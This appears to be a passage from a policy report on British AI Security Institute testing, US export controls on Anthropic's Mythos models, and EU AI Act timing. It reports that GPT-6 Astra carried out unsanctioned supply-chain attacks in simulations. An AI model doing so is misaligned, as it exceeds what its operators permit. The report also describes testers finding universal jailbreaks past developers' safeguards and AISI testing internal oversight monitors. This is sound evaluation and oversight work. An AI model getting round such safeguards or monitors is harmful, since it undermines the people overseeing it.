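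The third benefit is credibility. AISI does not sell models or depend on developers for income, so its opinion counts for more than a developer's own. Legal changes may have made this more valuable, since signatories of the EU's Code normally need independent outside evaluators and California requires large developers to disclose whether they used any. An AISI test could help with both, although the EU's AI Office would decide whether it met the Code's standard.

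But a test also takes up engineers' time shortly before a launch, when they have little to spare. It exposes trade secrets to another organisation and may produce an embarrassing finding. Companies have evidently found testing worthwhile despite these drawbacks, since they take part even though AISI cannot punish them for refusing.

### What the tests have changed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri take their figure of dozens of vulnerabilities from the British technology ministry's annual report for 2025–26. The figure does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed. The developers' accounts are more useful because they describe what the companies did next.

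In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on vulnerabilities in its safeguards against biological misuse. The reports concerned GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can act on websites. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by further training the filters that catch dangerous requests.

Anthropic described a larger change in the same month. AISI and its US counterpart had found a way around Anthropic's safeguards that worked for many kinds of harmful request and escaped detection. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching that one weakness.

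These fixes are some of the best evidence that a foreign government has changed frontier models worldwide, since repairing a shared safeguard also protects customers outside Britain. The companies credited AISI, so its influence is clearer here than in the new paragraphs of their safety frameworks. The US institute deserves part of the credit, and the companies might have found the same weaknesses later on their own. But OpenAI had already tested GPT-5 extensively when AISI found an attack that got past every layer of protection.

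Even with this testing, the decision to release GPT-5 remained OpenAI's alone. According to the system card, the company was still working on a fix for that attack when it released the model. It argued, plausibly, that anyone developing such an attack in practice would have triggered many warnings and lost their account.

No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of an AISI test. The closest case is perhaps Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in 2026. AISI tested the model and found a significant improvement in multi-step cyberattacks, but nothing public suggests that this result led to the restriction. A few short delays could have gone unreported, since a company might not announce one and AISI would probably keep it confidential.

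AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. However, the time they needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The report does not show how much of this improvement came from AISI's advice, and the companies had their own reasons to invest in safeguards.

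Public evidence for 2026 shows more about what AISI found than about how the companies responded. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. These results can help governments and businesses prepare their defences even if the developer changes nothing.

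AISI has also begun testing the monitors that developers use to supervise AI inside their own companies. This gives Britain some insight into how these companies use AI internally, although no British law entitles AISI to see these systems.

### Testing institutes in other countries

Governments in ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Most do different work from AISI:

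| Country | Body | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI (CAISSI since 2026), founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute | Tests of frontier models by agreement with developers |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 | Guidance on how to evaluate and attack-test AI systems |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University, designated in 2024 | Research on testing and safe use |
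| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024 | Research, with C$50 million over its first five years |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute within a state research institute, founded in November 2024 | Research and evaluation |
| France | INESIA, founded in January 2025 | Coordination of existing public laboratories and agencies |

Outside Britain and the United States, no institute is publicly known to test the leading American models regularly before release. Japan may be moving toward such testing, since its institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. The gap is partly due to money, as AISI spends more than ten times as much a year as Canada planned to spend on its institute. AISI also started earlier, and developers have little reason to repeat the same test with a dozen governments. A smaller institute might do better to specialise, for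 example in how models behave in languages that American developers test less.

Some countries rely on AISI instead. AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with Canada in 2024, and Australia's institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and work with AISI on evaluation methods. OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites a month later, but better evaluation methods would not have entitled Australia to hear about the breach sooner.

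### The debate over compulsory testing

AISI's arrangement is weak because a developer can end it at any time, and in practice Washington can too. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access after 17 days. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that AISI was again testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

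In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that the voluntary system affected the design of tests as well as access to models. Evaluators it interviewed thought current practice suited the companies better than the public or regulators.

Keir Starmer's Labour government, formed in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence. Ministers repeatedly postponed the bill and never introduced it.

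The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, reopened the question on 18 November 2026 with *Guardrails for growth*. The committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor the disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee that a company will act if AISI considers a model more dangerous than the company does. AISI's current work addresses some of the ten gaps that the committee listed, but only in part:

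| Gap in the British framework | What AISI can do about it now |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm | Study possible limits, without power to impose them |
| No legal power to get access to models | Ask the developer |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Test some claims, if the developer agrees |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Test some internal monitors and give advice |
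| No duty to provide evidence of safety before release | Produce some of this evidence itself |
| No duty to report incidents | Ask, and disclose incidents in its own tests |
| No power to restrict or stop a release | Warn the developer or ministers |
| Weak safeguards for models that no one can recall | Test open-weight models and study their safeguards |
| Weak liability and compensation | Nothing directly |
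| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing directly |

The committee did not think a testing law alone would be enough. It also wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, stronger digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international agreement.

Eleven days later, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read out part of the letter at the hearing on 30 November. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026),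 they added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems.

This is an argument for more scrutiny, but if nobody knows how to prove that a more powerful system is safe, a law requiring a test before release would not provide that proof. It would give the government earlier warning of some dangers and a chance to object.

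Burnham responded with four principles. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and he suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. So far he has only asked companies to cooperate. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that he had offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government's latest budget included another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

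On 5 December the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty the next day. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that no single country could pass such a law alone and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created, according to reporting by The Guardian that Constantin cites.

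The government is less opposed to compulsion than this suggests. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not become law by the end of November. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the amendment as broad permission to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. The bill could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used the developer's model.

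The government describes the clause more modestly than Smith, who opposes it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the purpose is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that regulations will set out the details after consultation. Those regulations will determine how much AISI or another body can demand. A power to investigate incidents involving essential services would be much narrower than a duty to test every frontier model before release. But if Smith has read the clause correctly, one part of the government is seeking powers that Reynolds thinks could drive developers away.

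### Would a testing law cost Britain its access?

Reynolds is right that Britain cannot control where companies develop AI. According to Constantin, Byrne replied that Parliament can still set conditions for AI sold in Britain. They therefore disagree about what developers would do if Parliament set them.

Developers would be unlikely to leave Britain over the cost of a test. If a developer earned $300 million a year in profit from Britain and spent $5 million on compulsory tests, to use invented figures again, leaving would save it $5 million and lose it $300 million. But a British law could encourage other countries to demand their own tests, so the developer might resist the British law to prevent the others.

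Other governments' experience also counts against Reynolds's fear. No frontier developer has left the EU over its rules on evaluation and outside testing. Illinois, which has less than a fifth of Britain's population, has enacted a law requiring independent evaluation. But an American company would find it harder to leave a US state than a foreign country, and the law is too new to show how developers will react. Google has a further reason to stay in Britain because Google DeepMind is headquartered there.

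British customers have rarely had to wait for frontier models under existing law. GovAI found that the model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index never reached the UK late. Meta delayed or withheld about 15 per cent of its releases in the UK, twice the overall rate. But Britain has never had a compulsory test, so these figures only show how companies reacted to milder rules, mainly on data protection.

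A developer is more likely to delay a model's British release than to leave the British market. If it waited until its worldwide launch to start a four-week British test, British customers would get the model four weeks late. If it replaced its best model every three months, Britain would be a generation behind for almost a third of the time. That could make British computer systems harder to defend, because attackers elsewhere would have the newer model. The law could avoid much of this delay by allowing testing before the worldwide launch, as AISI does now, and by accepting the tests companies already carry out for the EU.

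Developers can also withhold some models from Britain without leaving the British market. GovAI points to recent models that companies first offered only to chosen organisations, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos. No company has to include British banks or government agencies among them. A law that applied to models on sale might not help those banks and agencies, since the company would not be offering the model to the British public.

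The officials' worry about AISI's early access is harder to dismiss, because a legal right to test models might leave AISI with worse tests. A company that wants AISI's help can explain its safeguards, provide special versions of a model and answer questions the same day, while one that resents the test can provide only the minimum, through its lawyers. Parliament could require "adequate" access, but someone would have to define it for each model, and the Code does not define it exactly either.

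But developers' goodwill has not been dependable. Three of four developers failed to give the promised access in 2024, and in September 2026 a White House request was enough to interrupt access. Companies also work with safety regulators where testing is compulsory, as Metreweli's comparison with aircraft and medicines implies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept cooperating with AISI since the EU's binding duties took effect, so a legal requirement in one place does not seem to end voluntary cooperation in another. This is weaker evidence of how they would respond if AISI itself gained the power to compel them.

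Parliament could keep testing separate from enforcement. A law could require an independent evaluation before release by a qualified evaluator of the company's choice, and a different body could enforce the requirement. Companies could still choose AISI, and would still have reasons to. The regulator could act against a developer that refused all outside testing, while little would change for developers that already cooperate. But a reluctant company could pick the least demanding evaluator, so the regulator would need to set minimum standards.

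A testing law would have done little about the interruption in September, because the obstacle was the US government. Britain could not have made it withdraw its request, even by refusing to let the companies sell an untested model. A developer facing both the ban and the request would probably have postponed the British launch. Reynolds's fear of losing access is therefore most convincing when the US government opposes the test, and much less so when only the company objects.

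## How the US government limits foreign influence over its developers

The White House request that interrupted AISI's testing in September was one of several steps the US government took in 2026 to control which foreigners could access American models. Since early 2025, the government has also used tariff threats and visa bans to oppose EU digital rules. Controlling access got results within hours, but the effect of trade pressure on the AI Act is much harder to establish.

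### Who may use Mythos

Most of the disputes over access concerned Mythos, a family of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only one of the US government's steps was clearly a legal order:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind of act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Company's choice | The group grew to about 200 |
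| Late April | The White House opposed adding about 70 organisations | Objection without legal force | Anthropic still expanded the programme |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Legal order | The department lifted it on 30 June |
| Late June | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | Request | OpenAI delayed the full public launch |
| July | Washington reportedly took control of the lists of early users | Disputed; the White House calls it voluntary | Anthropic was still coordinating access with the government in September |
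| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only, without an AISI test | Company's choice, coordinated with the government | AISI reportedly regained access to new models in October |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5 | Company's choice, after EU lobbying | The agency began testing it, but did not get version 5.1 |
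| 24 September | Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI | Request | The White House had reportedly reversed it by 11 October |

Anthropic itself chose the April restriction. It shared the model with a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google because it feared a public release would endanger critical infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The expansion the White House opposed would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* says the government objected over security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), and the programme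 later grew well beyond 120 organisations.

The EU also wanted access to Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get the model. A Commission spokesperson said it would use the AI Office's new powers from August to obtain Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. By 1 June Anthropic had told them that ENISA could join the programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

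### The June export order

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring every foreign national from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had stronger safeguards and had been on sale for only a few days. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

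The government never published the order or its legal basis. It most likely relied on a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

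Officials acted because they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and feared that hostile states or criminals would use it. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reportedly warned about the jailbreak. CIA Director John Ratcliffe later compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites New York Times reporting that some officials later came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading.

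The order interrupted ENISA's plans, but several reports overstated the disruption. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access. But ENISA had only an offer, and the terms were still under discussion. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes an agency source who said access was "not yet confirmed". ENISA and Anthropic still planned to meet on 18 June, six days after the order, when Anthropic would have to reconcile its offer with the new restrictions (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*).

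Cisco and the American industrial security firm Dragos could still use an older version, Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

Foreign governments objected to losing the models and to how it happened. The European Commission's spokesperson accepted that such models raise serious security concerns, but argued that any measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (China Daily, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*). French politicians from the far right to the far left called for less dependence on American technology. Many Europeans saw the order as the "kill switch" they had long feared (Nolan,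 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

### Whether the order was aimed at foreigners

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes the "kill switch" reading. The government reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When Anthropic did not do so, export control was the only legal tool officials could use immediately, and it regulates what foreigners receive. In the 1990s, the United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it at home.

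Other laws were a poor fit. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared national emergency and a threat that comes largely from abroad, and their exception for informational materials might cover a model's text. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things. No US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medicine. On this account, the order singled out foreigners because the statute it relied on did so.

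Christakis still criticizes the result because the order shut out a French or British expert defending a hospital's computers but not a criminal with an American passport. One former US official called it "absurd" that the US government allowed exports of advanced chips to China while forbidding a Canadian in the United States to use a leading model.

The argument is persuasive for 12 June but less so for the weeks that followed. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House told it there was "zero chance". When the US government first relaxed the order on 26 June, it let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, but no foreign organisations. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*). Washington may not have set out to exclude its allies, but it gave US organisations priority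 over them.

Anthropic also had to make commitments in return. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listed them. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the company also promised to let federal authorities test frontier models before release. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that, before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added filters to block attempts to bypass its safeguards.

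These are much the same things the EU and Britain want from developers: early access, reports of misuse and stronger safeguards. The US government got them in 18 days with one letter, and the new filters protected users everywhere. No action by AISI or the AI Office is known to have taken a frontier model off the market worldwide.

### From orders to requests

In June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system under which developers could offer the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. After that, the US government relied mainly on requests. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although Sam Altman complained that the process was not "optimal". The White House completed the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News, so foreign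 governments could not read the rules that might determine when they would see a new model.

In July CNBC reported that a new federal programme called Gold Eagle would decide which organisations got early access to new models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had drawn up their own lists. According to Quartz (2026), companies would need the government's approval before bringing partners into a launch. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises both accounts. If the sources were right, a foreign agency that persuaded a developer to share a model could still have needed the US government's consent.

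A request from the US government is hard for these companies to refuse. The Commerce Department had just shown that it could shut down a product overnight, and Lutnick wrote in his letter that it could do so again. Anthropic also had federal contracts to protect and was preparing to go public. Bove points out that open hostility from the administration could have disrupted that plan, because investors would worry about the government switching off the company's models.

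ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed this on 10 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether its pressure made the difference. The AI Office's powers had begun five weeks earlier, so Anthropic had a reason to settle the matter. However, OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, which suggests that a willing company needs little pressure when Washington doesn't obstruct it.

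ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission plans to have a secure platform for testing such models by the end of 2026. The platform could address one reasonable American concern about theft, since each new organisation with a copy or an account gives thieves another way in.

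### The request to keep models from AISI

Britain lost influence in the same weeks that the EU gained some. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched the model on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, which it had never done before with a new model. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards only three months earlier. Anthropic wrote that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and foreign partners. So the decision was formally Anthropic's, but the company probably would not have made it alone.

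On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days before Politico's report, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

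Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the US government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That makes some sense for models that can find unknown flaws in software, because whoever has the model first can start repairing those flaws first. A senior official told Politico that these were American companies and that the US had followed this policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra around the time of its release three weeks earlier, so either US agencies had finished with Astra very quickly or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed. President Trump's reason was more political: he said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models (Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей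 ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026)).

The argument against the request is that testing is less useful after launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* explains that testers can still find problems then, but have missed the period when the company can most easily change its safeguards. Those safeguards also protect American users, so the United States may have lost some of the benefit of AISI's work in order to test first, even though its own testing body has far less money than AISI.

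The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing frontier models again. The reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, repeats the Telegraph's explanation that the White House withdrew its request after Narayan lobbied privately. Britain does not seem to have softened its policy in exchange, since Narayan was about to argue publicly that the developers could not regulate themselves. An ally can evidently get a White House request withdrawn. But Britain had failed to get even an exemption from the export order in June, and neither the request nor its withdrawal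 involved a law that would prevent the White House from making a similar request again.

### Export controls and EU inspections

The June order came seven weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. If the US government issued a similar order now, a developer that gave a European inspector the access EU law requires could break US export law, which carries criminal penalties. Most developers would probably obey the US government and argue in the EU courts that they had no choice.

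A company might also avoid the conflict by keeping the model off the EU market. The AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on that market, so the Commission probably could not demand access to one that only approved US organisations may use. The US government can therefore, even unintentionally, take away much of the EU's authority over a model by limiting its release.

The Commission has one way around this. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the company sells Fable in Europe, the Commission could ask to evaluate the model without its safeguards and learn much of what it would have learned from Mythos. A US order that also banned foreigners from Fable, as one did in June, would prevent this.

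### Trade threats and visa bans

The US government has aimed its economic pressure on the EU mainly at the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and several countries' taxes on digital services, rather than at the AI Act.

| Date | US measure | European rules it concerned | AI Act named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | White House memorandum threatening tariffs and trade investigations | Digital services taxes, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act | No |
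| April 2025 | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | The draft Code of Practice | Yes, through its Code |
| August 2025 | President Trump's threat of tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and rules on digital services and markets | No |
| September 2025 | Threat of a trade investigation after the EU fined Google €2.95 billion | Competition law | No |
| November 2025 | Lutnick's offer of a better deal on steel and aluminium if the EU eased its digital rules | Digital rules in general | No |
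| December 2025 | Threat of fees and restrictions on European service companies | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives affecting US companies | No |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Mainly the Digital Services Act | No |

The trade investigations would use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs on a country whose practices it finds unfair to American business. In December 2025 the US trade representative named nine European companies that might suffer, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral AI. This part of the campaign came closest to the frontier AI industry with the threat to Mistral.

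The visa bans applied to the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and to four people who run organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The State Department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. Breton was also the commissioner responsible for the AI Act when the EU negotiated it, but the department objected to his role in the Digital Services Act. Even so, an official who enforces the AI Act could reasonably wonder whether imposing a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would lead to a similar ban.

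Only the April 2025 letter clearly opposed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported that the letter urged the Commission and several European governments not to adopt the Code in its existing form. The final Code came out three months later and was looser than the drafts on a few points. Developers had also lobbied for changes, so the letter may not have caused them.

The trade deal of summer 2025 did not change the AI Act either. In their joint statement of 21 August, the EU and the United States agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the only specific promise on digital regulation was that the EU would not charge internet companies for using telecoms networks. The EU insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable. Trump made his threat about tariffs and chips four days after the joint statement.

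The threats also did not stop the EU from enforcing the laws they targeted. It fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, and fined Google again in 2026.

### What the AI Omnibus delayed

The best evidence that pressure had some effect is the AI Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, five days before Lutnick made his steel offer in Brussels. Gao (2026) sets out the new timetable in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

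| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems sold on their own, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
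| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, or by a year for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay the duties of companies that build frontier models, and the Commission gained its powers over these companies on schedule.

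The EU also added a ban that was not in the Commission's original proposal, after the scandal over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's American company xAI. The ban forbids something xAI had been doing, so the EU would probably not have added it then if it had mainly been trying to please Washington.

### American pressure or European industry?

European companies asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already asked for a pause. In September Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, recommended postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

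There were also practical reasons, which would have made it difficult to enforce the rules on time even if nobody had objected to them. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the European standards bodies were late in producing them. National authorities were also unprepared. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be the single point of contact for supervision, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so.

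The argument for American influence rests mainly on timing. In July 2025 the Commission firmly ruled out any pause, and four months later it proposed one. The trade deal, Trump's threat of tariffs and the dispute over Google's fine all came in between. In November 2025 the Financial Times also quoted a senior EU official saying the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to the AI Act. But during the same four months, the standards bodies missed their deadline and Draghi made his recommendation.

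The changes in the Omnibus are better evidence than the timing of the Commission's proposal. The Omnibus postponed the rules that worried European manufacturers, banks and employers, but did not change the rules that the US government had attacked in its letter. European industry also did not get the pause in duties for general-purpose models that the July appeal had requested, which would have benefited both American developers and Mistral.

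American companies still gained from the delay. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Act's worldwide effect to be strongest among large US technology companies that sell high-risk systems, so the delay postpones whatever effect the high-risk rules would have had outside Europe. But any company selling such systems in the EU gets the same relief, wherever it is based.

European industry and the late standards were therefore probably the main causes of the delay. American pressure may have made it easier for the Commission to change its mind. It also gave European opponents of the rules another argument, since they could present a delay as a way to protect exports.

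The pressure could have more influence on how the Commission uses its powers. The Commission could fine OpenAI without a new law, and it would not have to explain publicly why it chose not to. The lack of fines so far is weak evidence of such influence, because the powers are so new. Fear of tariffs would be a more convincing explanation if the AI Office evaluated a model, found a serious breach and still took no action.

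## What middle powers can do together

Middle powers are the EU and countries other than the United States and China that have substantial economic or diplomatic influence. Tariff threats work best against a government acting alone. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan all set the same condition for frontier AI, the US government would have to fight four trade disputes to oppose it, and American importers would bear part of the cost of each.

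A joint condition would make it harder for a developer to play regulators off against each other, for instance by promising an early launch or a new data centre to whichever one demands the least. Governments could also share testing. If ten of them each ran the same $5 million test, they would spend $50 million in total, and the developer's engineers would answer the same questions ten times.

### How a coalition changes the company's choice

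The earlier payoff model compared the cost of complying with the expected loss from defying a rule. To see what a coalition adds, suppose a developer makes a yearly profit of $12 billion: $3 billion in the EU, $1 billion each in Britain and Japan, $0.5 billion each in Canada and South Korea, and $6 billion elsewhere, mostly in the United States. These figures are invented, as are three further assumptions:

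- A separate version for the markets with the condition costs $0.4 billion, however many markets share it.
- Complying everywhere costs 5 per cent of the profit from markets without the condition, because some customers there prefer the old product.
- A company that defies the condition has a 6 per cent chance of losing each market that set it. There are no fines.

The table shows what each choice would cost, in billions, with the cheapest in bold.

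| Who sets the condition | Profit at stake | Comply everywhere | Separate version | Defy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 3 | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.18** |
| All five | 6 | **0.30** | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| All except Canada | 5.5 | **0.325** | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| All except Britain | 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | **0.30** |

The company would defy the condition if only the EU set it, but would comply worldwide if all five markets did. Defying all five would put twice as much profit at stake, and complying worldwide would cost a third less because fewer customers could still buy the old version.

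If Britain drops out, the company goes back to defying the rule. Canada could drop out without changing the result, and it would be tempted to, because Canadians would still get the safer model while their government avoided a quarrel with Washington. But if South Korea did the same, the company would again defy the rule. A departure could also make the remaining governments look less determined. If that lowered the chance of exclusion from 6 to 5 per cent, Canada's exit alone would make defiance cheaper than compliance.

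All this assumes that every member asks for the same thing. Five different tests would cost more than one and might require several versions of the product.

The US government can also encourage other governments to negotiate with it separately. A government that can get an exemption for itself has less reason to insist that the others get one too. Britain, for example, reportedly got AISI's early access back by lobbying the White House privately.

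### What governments have set up

None of the existing initiatives can force a developer to do anything:

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it can require | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries, including the US, and the EU | Nothing | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing | A statement |
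| Technology Stability Board | No members yet | Undecided | Talks between ministers |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nine countries and nine companies | Nothing enforceable | Written promises |
| EU push for a global agreement | Possibly all members of the G7, G20 or UN | Nothing unless states agree to be bound | Talks |

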